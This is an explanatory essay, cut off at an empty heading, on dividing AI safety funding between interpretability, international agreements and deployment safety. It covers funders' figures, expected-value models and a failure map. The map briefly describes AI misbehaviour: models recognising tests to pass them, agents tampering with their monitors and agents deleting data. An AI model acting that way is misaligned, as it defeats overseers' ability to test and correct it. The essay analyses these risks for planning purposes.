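# How to divide AI safety resources between interpretability, international agreements and deployment safety

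## The three kinds of work and who pays for them

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of goals that nobody gave them. A handful of philanthropies, several governments and the companies that build the most capable systems (frontier models) pay for most of it. The work they fund includes research into how models work inside, agreements between states, and the testing and safeguarding of models in use. These three kinds of work require very different people and skills.

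A funder with $100 million to spend over two years might receive three proposals. A research group wants to study how large models work internally. A policy institute wants to do the preparatory work for an agreement among the governments whose companies lead in AI. A testing organisation wants to attack models before their release and keep a team ready to respond when something goes wrong afterwards. Each proposal could use the whole sum, at least in theory, and nobody knows where the first serious failure will start.

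### What a grant buys

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into more text through billions of arithmetic steps that no programmer wrote by hand. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from these internal computations. Researchers might train a probe, a small program that reads the model's intermediate values as it runs and flags signs of a harmful action, or look for features, the internal variables that stand for particular concepts. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 invitation for grant applications from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), includes both kinds of work. The grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million and could cover salaries, rented computing power, fees for using commercial models, data from human workers, the start-up costs of a university lab, or a whole new institute. Besides funding, researchers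 need access to a model's weights, but ordinary customers can only send and receive text. Researchers must therefore either study models whose weights have been released or reach an agreement with a developer that has not released them.

An international agreement is a commitment between states on AI development or use, ranging from a joint summit statement to a binding treaty. Governments pay for negotiators, technical advisers who can assess whether a proposed limit makes sense, and verification that each party is complying. Philanthropists cannot sign treaties, so they fund earlier stages of the work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions past support for two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, to explore enforcement mechanisms on computer chips and the protection of model weights. Inspectors might one day use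 such tools, but this research is still far from producing a treaty. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has paid for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. It also gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups across roughly 130 organisations in AI policy and biosecurity. These are ordinary policy grants that mostly pay for staff time.

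Deployment safety covers the tests, safeguards, monitoring and incident response for models in use, including use inside the company that developed them. It includes red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Open Philanthropy describes a blue team that tries to make a system follow its safety rules with very high reliability, and a red team that looks for cases where it breaks them. Deployment safety also includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One example is Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that Percy Liang's group at Stanford built with a grant from Coefficient Giving and that testers now run on frontier models before release. Such grants pay for engineers, specialists in subjects such as virology or network security, secure test facilities, and a large number of queries to the model. Monitoring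 and incident response are harder for an outsider to fund, because the developer holds the records of what users and models did.

Some projects belong to two of the three kinds. A probe, for example, begins as interpretability research and, if it works, is later used to raise alerts in a running product. A sensible rule is to count the cost of inventing and validating the probe under interpretability and the cost of running it under deployment safety. A good deal of safety work fits none of the three kinds, such as new training methods, mathematical theory and courses for newcomers to the field.

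### What "limited" means

Money is the obvious limit on AI safety work. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024. A new funder giving $50 million a year would add perhaps a tenth to that philanthropic total.

Experienced researchers may be the first resource to run out. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, plans to use its 2025 funding commitments, including by growing from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If one researcher costs, for illustration, $500,000 a year including computing power, a third of the $100 million would employ about 33 people for two years, roughly the number FAR.AI hopes to reach. If those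 people come from other safety groups, the field would gain fewer than 33 researchers.

Grantmakers' time is also limited, because they have to read proposals, call referees and notice when projects stall. Coefficient Giving has about 30 grant staff on AI safety, and its main AI fund lists 184 public grants for 2025, or roughly six per person. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder with about eight employees, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving concedes that it was slow to act on its view that technical safety work had become more valuable, and that by 2025 it was "playing catch-up", though it had money throughout that period.

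Access to frontier models is scarce in a different way, because a few companies control it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI considers frontier developers uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing. Outside researchers can do some of this research if a funder supplies computing power as well as money.

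Officials' attention is the hardest resource to buy. Ministers have room for only a few subjects, and a diplomat who spends a month on AI has less time for trade. The source of the money also matters in policy work, which a funder used to paying for research may miss. Coefficient Giving points out that a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiably European backers, and a right-of-centre group from having right-of-centre ones. Many groups also want each donor to supply only a minority of their budget. A funder who offered the policy institute all $100 million could therefore weaken it.

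### Who spends what

The OpenAI Foundation shows how much the sum a funder announces can differ from the sum it spends. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and holds a large stake in the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, puts that stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025, a figure that changes with the company's valuation. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year. Nearly all of this seems to have gone to community groups, since Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them. The year before, the nonprofit gave about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research, the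 effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

Giving rose steeply in 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year, including the first instalments of an earlier $25 billion commitment. Both sums cover medical research as well as AI risks. The programme closest to safety is called AI resilience. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants for it. These grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, and he doesn't say how the money is divided. Another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits, according to the OpenAI Foundation's October announcement, *Supporting Communities* (2026). By December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several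 hundred million, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

The older funders are nominally smaller but give more regularly. Coefficient Giving, still the largest in the field, gave around $1 billion in 2025 across about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and is more than doubling its AI safety giving in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of that year to $266 million by June 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, has typically given $30–40 million a year in about 100 grants and plans to give $20–40 million in 2026.

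Britain, a prominent government funder, put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models. The Institute also runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that over £27 million was available through the fund and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Recipients get cash, computing power and mentoring from the Institute's scientists. The £27 million is the total available rather than the amount already granted, since a second round was still to come.

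| Funder | Sum | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Announced, no end date | Disease research and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | Planned in March 2026 for the next year | All programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Close to final in 2026 | AI resilience, four areas |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $41 million | Granted in 2025 | Almost entirely community groups |
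| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion | Given in 2025 | All causes |
| Longview | Over $60 million | Directed in 2025 | AI risk, largely other donors' money |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Planned for 2026 | AI safety and some other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | Planned for 2026 | Mostly catastrophic risk from AI |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Available from February 2026 | Alignment research |

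The table omits developers' own safety teams. Zaremba writes that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no figure. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to a team working on aligning systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Leaving out in-house work distorts the picture most for deployment safety, because developers operate the safeguards on their own products.

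### Why the column does not add up

Adding up the table's figures will count some money more than once, because the same money can appear in the totals of a donor, a pooled fund and a government programme. For example, the Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors.

Money can pass through a longer chain, as with the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's size at over $10 million and names the Meridian Institute as its first manager. Observer reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, evidently the same one. The fund is also one of the five principal supporters behind FAR.AI's $30 million,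 so the same dollar could appear in three organisations' announcements. Coefficient Giving, another of the five, has also given money to a fellow supporter, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Counting only the original donors or only the final recipients avoids counting the same money twice.

Sorting the money by kind of work is harder still. FAR.AI's commitments pay for research on robustness and deception, a new division that will work on ways to check developers' safety claims, fellowships and a series of workshops. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading of model transparency. An even split would give those seven about $13 million, but the foundation never said it would split the money evenly. According to Business Today, the Alignment Project's portfolio includes economics,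 game theory and cryptography, and the British government did not say how much of the portfolio goes to interpretability.

Only a little of this money can be confidently assigned to one of the three kinds of work. The AI Safety Fund's $10 million leans towards deployment safety, because independent evaluations are among its stated aims, though it supports other research as well. The UK AI Security Institute leans the same way. None of the funders' figures here gives a separate sum for interpretability or international agreements. The Future Matters grant is about the closest to funding for international agreements, and it pays for coordination among nonprofits. A funder who wants to know which kind of work is short of money would do better to ask the twenty or so largest recipients how their staff divide their time than to try to infer it from press releases.

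### Expected value

Comparing the three proposals also requires a common way to score uncertain results. The usual one is expected value, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. For example, a shop offers two years of repair cover on a washing machine for $40. If the machine has a 5% chance of breaking down in that time and a repair costs $300, the expected cost of going without cover is 0.05 × $300, or $15. On average, buyers save money by declining the cover, though one in twenty of those who decline will have to pay $300 for a repair.

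The same calculation works for grants. Suppose, for illustration, that the interpretability proposal has a 10% chance of lowering the probability of a catastrophe by 20 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and otherwise achieves nothing. The testing proposal has an 80% chance of lowering it by 2 basis points. Both estimates should measure what the next dollar adds (its marginal value) compared with what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual). The first proposal then has an expected value of 0.10 × 20 = 2 basis points and the second 0.80 × 2 = 1.6. The interpretability proposal is slightly better, although it has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. If its true chance of success is 7%, its expected value falls to 1.4 basis points and the testing proposal is better.

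## Defining the budget, the harm to be reduced and the margin

The scores of 2 and 1.6 basis points mean little until the funder has decided what it can spend money on, what it counts as a catastrophe and how large a grant the score refers to. Two funders who make these decisions differently can rank the same proposals in opposite orders, even if they agree on all the facts.

### Who decides

A foundation can pay for research that no company would profit from and wait ten years for a result, but it cannot sign a treaty or force a developer to accept a test. A government can do both, but it has to defend the spending to voters who have other uses for the money. A developer can change its models or delay their release, although it cannot bind its competitors and may be reluctant to pay for work that mainly helps them.

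The same project can therefore deserve different scores depending on who funds it. A developer that builds a probe for its own models can start using it as soon as it works, but a university lab with an equally good probe must first persuade a developer to run it.

The budget should include only resources the decision-maker can still reallocate. A foundation with $100 million for two years that has already promised $60 million to existing grantees has $40 million to divide. For a developer, dollars may matter less than computing power and senior engineers' time, and a foreign ministry might reasonably measure its budget in negotiators.

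### Which harm counts

One option is to count every event above a fixed size, such as 100 deaths (a line that an expert survey has used) or $10 billion in damage. Another is to count only extinction and events close to it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $10 million lowers the probability of each kind of event by the following amounts, in basis points:

| $10 million spent on | Any event above 100 deaths | Extinction-level events only |
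|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2 | 0.3 |
| International agreements | 1 | 0.4 |
| Deployment safety | 6 | 0.1 |

Deployment safety ranks first under the low threshold and last under the high one, and international agreements rank the opposite way. Other invented numbers would give other rankings, but a reversal like this is easy to produce because under the low threshold an accident that kills 150 people counts the same as one that kills billions.

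When expected deaths are counted instead of events, the second column again determines the ranking. If the smaller events kill 1,000 people each, the deployment grant saves less than one life in expectation by preventing them, and about 80,000 by removing a tenth of a basis point of extinction risk in a world of 8 billion. The second column also contains the estimates with the least evidence behind them, so a funder who distrusts those estimates has a reason to score proposals both ways and see whether the order changes.

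Counting only extinction poses a further problem for governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a state which treated the loss of future generations as morally overwhelming would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They instead propose applying ordinary cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people.

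Their example is an American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they project would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a world of under 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in the catastrophe would be at least 5/9, so across 330 million Americans the programme saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a "statistical life" by what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and the bottom of its range is about $7 million. At that value, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The programme therefore passes the test even when the only benefit counted is American lives saved.

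The weakest input is the 10-basis-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar because the programme need only prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds that fit the present evidence. AI also accounts for only about $10 billion of the cost, so the result doesn't help much with dividing an AI budget. It does show how a government might weigh costs and benefits, and why cooperation could change the answer. On these figures, a $1 trillion programme that achieved the same reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

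A funder who adopts both limits in the low threshold, 100 deaths and $10 billion in damage, also sets a much lower limit for deaths than for damage. At the department's main value for a statistical life, $11.8 million, 100 deaths come to about $1.2 billion, and it takes roughly 850 deaths to reach $10 billion.

### The next $10 million

A field can be extremely valuable while the next grant to it achieves very little, and the two are easy to confuse. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a forum post, tried to estimate the value of one more researcher. It gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, then divided by the number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. If 500 people had a 7% chance and 1,000 had 10%, the average researcher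 in the larger group would contribute 1 basis point, but the last 500 would add only 0.6 each.

Blocks of $10 million are convenient for these estimates. Each is a tenth of the $100 million budget and around 2% of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024, so the funder can estimate the value of one block, assume it has been spent, and then estimate the next. A second block for a testing organisation may be worth less than the first, because the organisation will already have hired the best engineers.

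Considering much smaller blocks of funding can mislead. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) once saw it as an advantage that nobody worked on certain animal welfare problems, but later realised it was also a disadvantage. Someone has to build up the knowledge from nothing and then start an organisation in which every employee is a beginner. A reader commented on the post that funders should therefore judge neglect by the size of the investment they plan. Set-up costs might use up a $200,000 grant, while $10 million would easily cover them.

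### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known method for comparing causes at the margin came from Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 in the work that became Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, later published a version with exact definitions. It multiplies three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

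The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. In an invented example, a field spends $200 million on a risk of 500 basis points, so solving 1% of the problem removes 5 basis points. If 1% more money solves 0.02% of the problem, a grant of $10 million, which raises spending by 5%, reduces the risk by 5 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.5 basis points.

The formula is true by definition because the middle terms cancel. Funders go wrong when they take neglectedness, the easiest ratio to look up, as a sign that the whole product is large. The essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers a world in which all donors have the same values and good information. They would move money from worse opportunities to better ones until every funded cause offered the same return at the margin. The causes with no funding would be those that donors had rightly rejected, so the most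 neglected causes would be the worst.

Real donors are less well informed and disagree more, so neglect is weak evidence for funding a field rather than evidence against it. Suppose two fields look equally promising and one receives $50 million while the other receives $100 million. Under the usual assumption of diminishing returns, the next dollar looks twice as valuable in the smaller field. If funders have stayed away because they know the work there is only half as promising as it looks, that advantage disappears. The essay suggests looking for causes that other funders undervalue because their values differ. In AI safety, a funder might ask whether a field is short of money because other funders considered it and declined, because their rules prevent them from paying for it, or because nobody has proposed anything.

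Returns can also rise before they fall. Feng argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. *Against neglectedness* objects that the framework cannot handle causes in which the work yields little until someone combines it at the end. Examples may include a verification scheme that lacks one essential country's consent and a law that is two votes short of passing.

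People disagree about how common rising returns are. A commenter on the neglectedness essay argued that research and development shows diminishing returns in many fields. The essay's author replied that the evidence concerned percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. For safety work, the better measure is presumably how much risk each researcher removes, and nobody has a data series for that.

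### Five factors

Nobody can look up tractability, the percentage of a problem that 1% more money would solve, and few people have any sense of whether it is 0.02% or 0.2%. It is easier to replace tractability and neglectedness with a chain of narrower questions that different people can answer.

In a hypothetical example with invented values, a foundation is considering spending $10 million on a tool that catches AI agents acting outside their instructions. The foundation puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at 5%, or 500 basis points.

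| Factor | Value | Basis points left |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 500 basis points | 500 |
| Share of the risk that the work touches | 50% | 250 |
| Fraction of that share removed if the work succeeds | 20% | 50 |
| Chance that the extra money tips the work into success | 4% | 2 |
| Chance that developers adopt the result | 50% | 1 |
| Chance that no one else would have paid | 50% | 0.5 |

The grant is still worth 0.5 basis points, as in the earlier example, but now an engineer can dispute the 20% and a policy specialist can dispute the second-to-last line. The meaning of "adoption" depends on the kind of work. For an international agreement, it would mean that states ratify the text and comply with it. For red-teaming, it would mean that a developer acts on what the testers find.

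The 4% figure accounts for rising returns. Suppose the tool needs more money before it works at all, and the engineers think the amount required is equally likely to be any total up to $250 million. Each $10 million then has a 4% chance of completing the job, even though most of these blocks would achieve nothing alone. If the engineers were sure the tool needed at least $50 million, the first $10 million would be worth nothing unless the foundation or somebody else supplied the rest.

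Each factor has to be estimated as if the ones before it had gone well. The 50% for adoption is the chance that developers use a tool that works, so lowering it because the tool might fail would be a mistake. Lowering the 20% because some developers may refuse the tool would also be a mistake, since the adoption factor already covers refusals.

The last factor is rough because it ignores what another foundation could do with the $10 million it would otherwise have spent on the project. If that money buys 0.2 basis points elsewhere, the true value of the grant is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 basis points. Funders who reason like this can end up waiting for each other to pay for a project they both like. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which Nuño Sempere wrote for the charity evaluator SoGive, compares this to a game of chicken.

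The chain doesn't account for work that does harm. Sempere takes seriously the possibility that the AI safety community has made things worse, for example by drawing the attention of less scrupulous people to how powerful AI could become. A funder can subtract an estimate of the harm. A 10% chance of raising the risk by 2 basis points is an expected increase of 0.2 basis points, which would lower the grant's expected risk reduction from 0.5 to 0.3.

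### A tenfold error

Since the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them becomes a tenfold error in the result. If the chance of tipping the work into success is 0.4% rather than 4%, the grant buys 0.05 basis points instead of 0.5, and if the chance is 40%, it buys 5.

A factor of 50% can be too high by any amount, but it can be too low by at most a factor of two, because no probability exceeds 100%. In the invented case, only the 4% could be ten times too low, so another week spent investigating that factor is the most likely to show that the work is much more cost-effective than estimated. An overestimate could be in any of the factors.

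Smaller errors also compound. If each of the five factors is twice what it should be, the true figure is 32 times smaller, at about 0.016 basis points. Random errors would partly cancel, but a grant applicant who is slightly optimistic about everything will overestimate every factor.

An error that affects every option equally doesn't change their ranking. A funder who estimates the total risk at 500 basis points when it is really 50 overstates the value of all three kinds of work tenfold, but would still choose the same one. The total matters when a funder is comparing AI safety with another cause, such as malaria, or deciding whether to spend at all.

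### What a basis point should cost

At 0.5 basis points for $10 million, the invented grant costs $20 million per basis point. Published figures for what a basis point costs or is worth, most of them collected or calculated by Sempere, run from under $2 million to tens of billions:

| Dollars per basis point | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| $5.4 million | All the money available for reducing existential risk, divided by all the risk |
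| $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Estimated cost of past AI safety research |
| $100 million to $1 billion | One forum user's gut feeling about the pool of grants |
| About $3 billion | The most that humanity could plausibly mobilise |
| $20 billion | An Open Philanthropy estimate of the value of saving the world |
| About $65 billion | The American benefit in Shulman and Thornley's example |

Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. The bottom two rows are estimates of worth, while a funder choosing among safety projects needs the price. The American figure also covers catastrophes that kill 5 billion people, rather than extinction, but that cannot explain a gap of several thousandfold.

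Sempere would enthusiastically fund anything that cost less than $5.4 million and reject anything that cost more than about $3 billion. His range for AI safety research has a median of about $27 million, so the hypothetical grant looks unremarkable. He based that range on his guess that the whole community has so far reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and SoGive's editors thought the true reduction could be higher. The range is also an average over past work, so it may make the next grant look more cost-effective than it would be.

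### Published models and the case against them

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, used quality-adjusted research years instead of basis points in its models of programmes that train or recruit researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one such year as a year's work, done now, by an average research scientist at peak productivity on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one.

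The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 working years ahead. It yields 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. The Center then adds factors one at a time. Its estimate for undergraduate research stipends starts at 560 research years per $1 million, rises to 2,600 when the model includes career prospects, and reaches 18,000 with the students' ability and choice of topic. It falls to 340 when the model also allows for people leaving the field and treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it lies in the future.

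That last step cut the estimates for all four student programmes by a factor of 20 to 70. Most of the cut was common to all four, so their ranking stayed the same at the Center's chosen discount rate. However, a student group at a top university ranked first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

The unit suits the Center's own question better than it would suit a funder choosing among the three kinds of work, because it measures only technical research. A diplomat who spent a year negotiating limits on AI would score zero. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), which covers a prize, a social event and a workshop, uses the same unit.

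Critics say such models present intuition as measurement. If the inputs are somebody's impressions, the output is too, however complex the code. The Center concedes much of this. It describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses", most of them supplied second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and says the models should support decisions rather than determine them. Sempere warns that someone who pushes direct estimates of risk far enough may stop believing their own numbers.

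Defenders of explicit calculations reply that funders who avoid them still make them implicitly. An expert who approves one grant and rejects another is applying some threshold that nobody can inspect. Sempere thinks checklists are no better, because a project that scores twice as many points isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

Readers can at least check an explicit model for errors. The Center compared its student programmes with paying a talented scientist directly for a year. It estimated 170 research years per $1 million for the scientist and 140 for the student group, assuming that the scientist had ten times average ability. On the forum page of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a reader who had read the published code reported that every ability setting he could see was equal to one, and asked where the ten came from. Without it, the scientist's figure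 would drop to about 17. The Center also assumed that the scientist would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. If there were a 50% chance that somebody else would have paid for the same work, that alone would reduce the 170 to 85 and put the student group ahead.

The critics are right that a lead of 170 to 140 is no reason to prefer one programme to the other. But readers could find and check the assumption that produced the lead, which they could not have done if the funder had relied on an expert's overall impression.

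## Mapping where failures could arise

The grant for a tool that catches disobedient AI agents scored 0.5 basis points partly because the foundation guessed that such a tool affects half of the total risk. A failure map is a table that gives this guess some structure by dividing the risk according to what causes a failure and when in a model's life the harm begins. The foundation spreads its 500 basis points over the cells, adds up the ones that a project could affect, and uses the sum instead of the original guess.

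### Causes and stages

A failure path is a route by which an AI system comes to cause serious harm, and it can start from any of five causes. A model may have hidden misaligned aims, pursuing something its developers never intended while appearing to behave well. People may misuse a model that works as designed. A model may also cause an accident without misaligned aims or misuse, as when an agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) deletes the wrong database. A model may be stolen or spread to people who won't maintain its safeguards. Finally, competition may lead companies or states to cut corners on safety.

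Failures could arise during training, testing, internal use by the developer, public release or the release of open weights. The last two differ because a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and switch it off, while anyone can download open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring.

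Each square in this example of a map holds one possible path.

| Cause | Training | Testing | Use inside the developer | Public release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden misaligned aims | The aim forms | The model recognises the test and passes it | An agent tampers with the systems that monitor it | Many copies act on the same aim | Copies run beyond the developer's reach |
| Misuse by people | A saboteur plants harmful data | A tester keeps a dangerous answer | An employee borrows a model that has no safeguards yet | A customer gets help with an attack | Users strip out the safeguards |
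| Accidents | A training run reaches outside systems | A test tool attacks a real target | An agent deletes working data | A clinic acts on a wrong answer | A flawed version stays in use for years |
| Theft or spread | A spy copies the weights | A contractor leaks them | An insider sells them | A rival imitates the model from its answers | Anyone can have a copy |
| Competition | A developer skips checks | It shortens the tests | It puts an untested model to work | It releases too early | It gives away weights to win users |

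*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, divides the subject differently. It sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. Those headings suit a research agenda, but the document deliberately leaves out policy research, so a funder who copied them would have no category for a race between two governments.

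Many paths to failure cross several squares. A misaligned aim may form in training, go unnoticed in testing and cause harm after release. To avoid counting the same risk three times, the funder can enter it once, in the square where the harm begins, and note the earlier squares where someone could have stopped it. A project then counts as addressing the path if it works in any of those squares.

Competition needs more care because it rarely causes harm directly and mostly makes other failures more likely. Its row should include only the risk it adds. To illustrate, if competition leads developers to rush testing, and this raises the risk of a misuse catastrophe from 20 basis points to 30, then 20 go under misuse and 10 under competition.

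### Weighting the causes

The largest attempt so far to put probabilities on separate AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications, and 214 completed all three rounds.

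The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems with aims of their own. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains on its page that each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030.

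The levels run from negligible to catastrophic. The middle one, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" extends to 1 million deaths or $10 billion. A catastrophe means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, but they did not assign a level to losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

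Experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective measures, but the survey didn't specify which ones. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe in each scenario for five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Row on the map |
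|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Several |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse by people |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | None |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Hidden misaligned aims |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Competition |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and even with mitigations none fell below 5%. These figures are far higher than the foundation's invented 500 basis points. The 21.5% figure equals 2,150 basis points, over a period half as long. Much of the difference probably comes from how "catastrophe" is defined. A $100 billion loss is a catastrophe on the MIT scale, but a funder concerned with extinction would hardly count it.

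Adding the percentages together would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The actual figure lies somewhere between, and the study did not collect estimates of it. The categories also overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

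The order of the risks is not much use to a funder either. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap. The order also depends on the question. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity.

The averages hide much disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues found was greatest about catastrophic outcomes. On misalignment, one expert expected that by 2030 models would finish engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought a catastrophe quite likely if nothing changed. Others wrote that AI systems have no goals of their own. An average of 17% could come from a panel that agrees on 17%, or from one in which half the members say 2% and half say 32%. In the second case nobody holds the average view, so the funder should try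 the map with both 2% and 32%.

The panel as a whole may also be too pessimistic. Its members were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though they defined catastrophe much more strictly, as about 800 million deaths. If the pessimism affects every risk equally, it raises the total without changing the relative weights.

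The last two columns of percentages can't show what works, because each expert imagined a different package of measures and nobody had to say whether any particular one would succeed. For the same reason, the study can't show that competitive dynamics are the easiest risk to reduce, even though they fell by about 60% between the scenarios and the other risks in the table fell by 39% to 47%.

Some of the 24 risks don't fit on the map. Five stayed above 10% even with mitigations, and three of those were power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. These can arise even when AI systems work as intended and nobody misuses them in the ordinary sense. Interpretability and red-teaming do little to reduce them, so a funder who cares most about these risks may need to budget for competition policy or labour protections instead.

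There are gaps in the other direction too. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* does not define a separate risk for the theft or spread of models. The nearest risk it defines is security vulnerabilities in AI systems, which covers unauthorised access but also much else.

A funder could still use the survey as a starting point. For example, it could guess at 15 points out of 100 for accidents and 15 for theft or spread, then divide the remaining 70 in proportion to the panel's figures for the other three categories. That gives 27 points to misuse (weapons and cyberattacks), 22 to hidden aims (misalignment) and 21 to competition (competitive dynamics). These weights are only an illustration, but anyone who disagrees can see which number to change.

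### Weighting the stages

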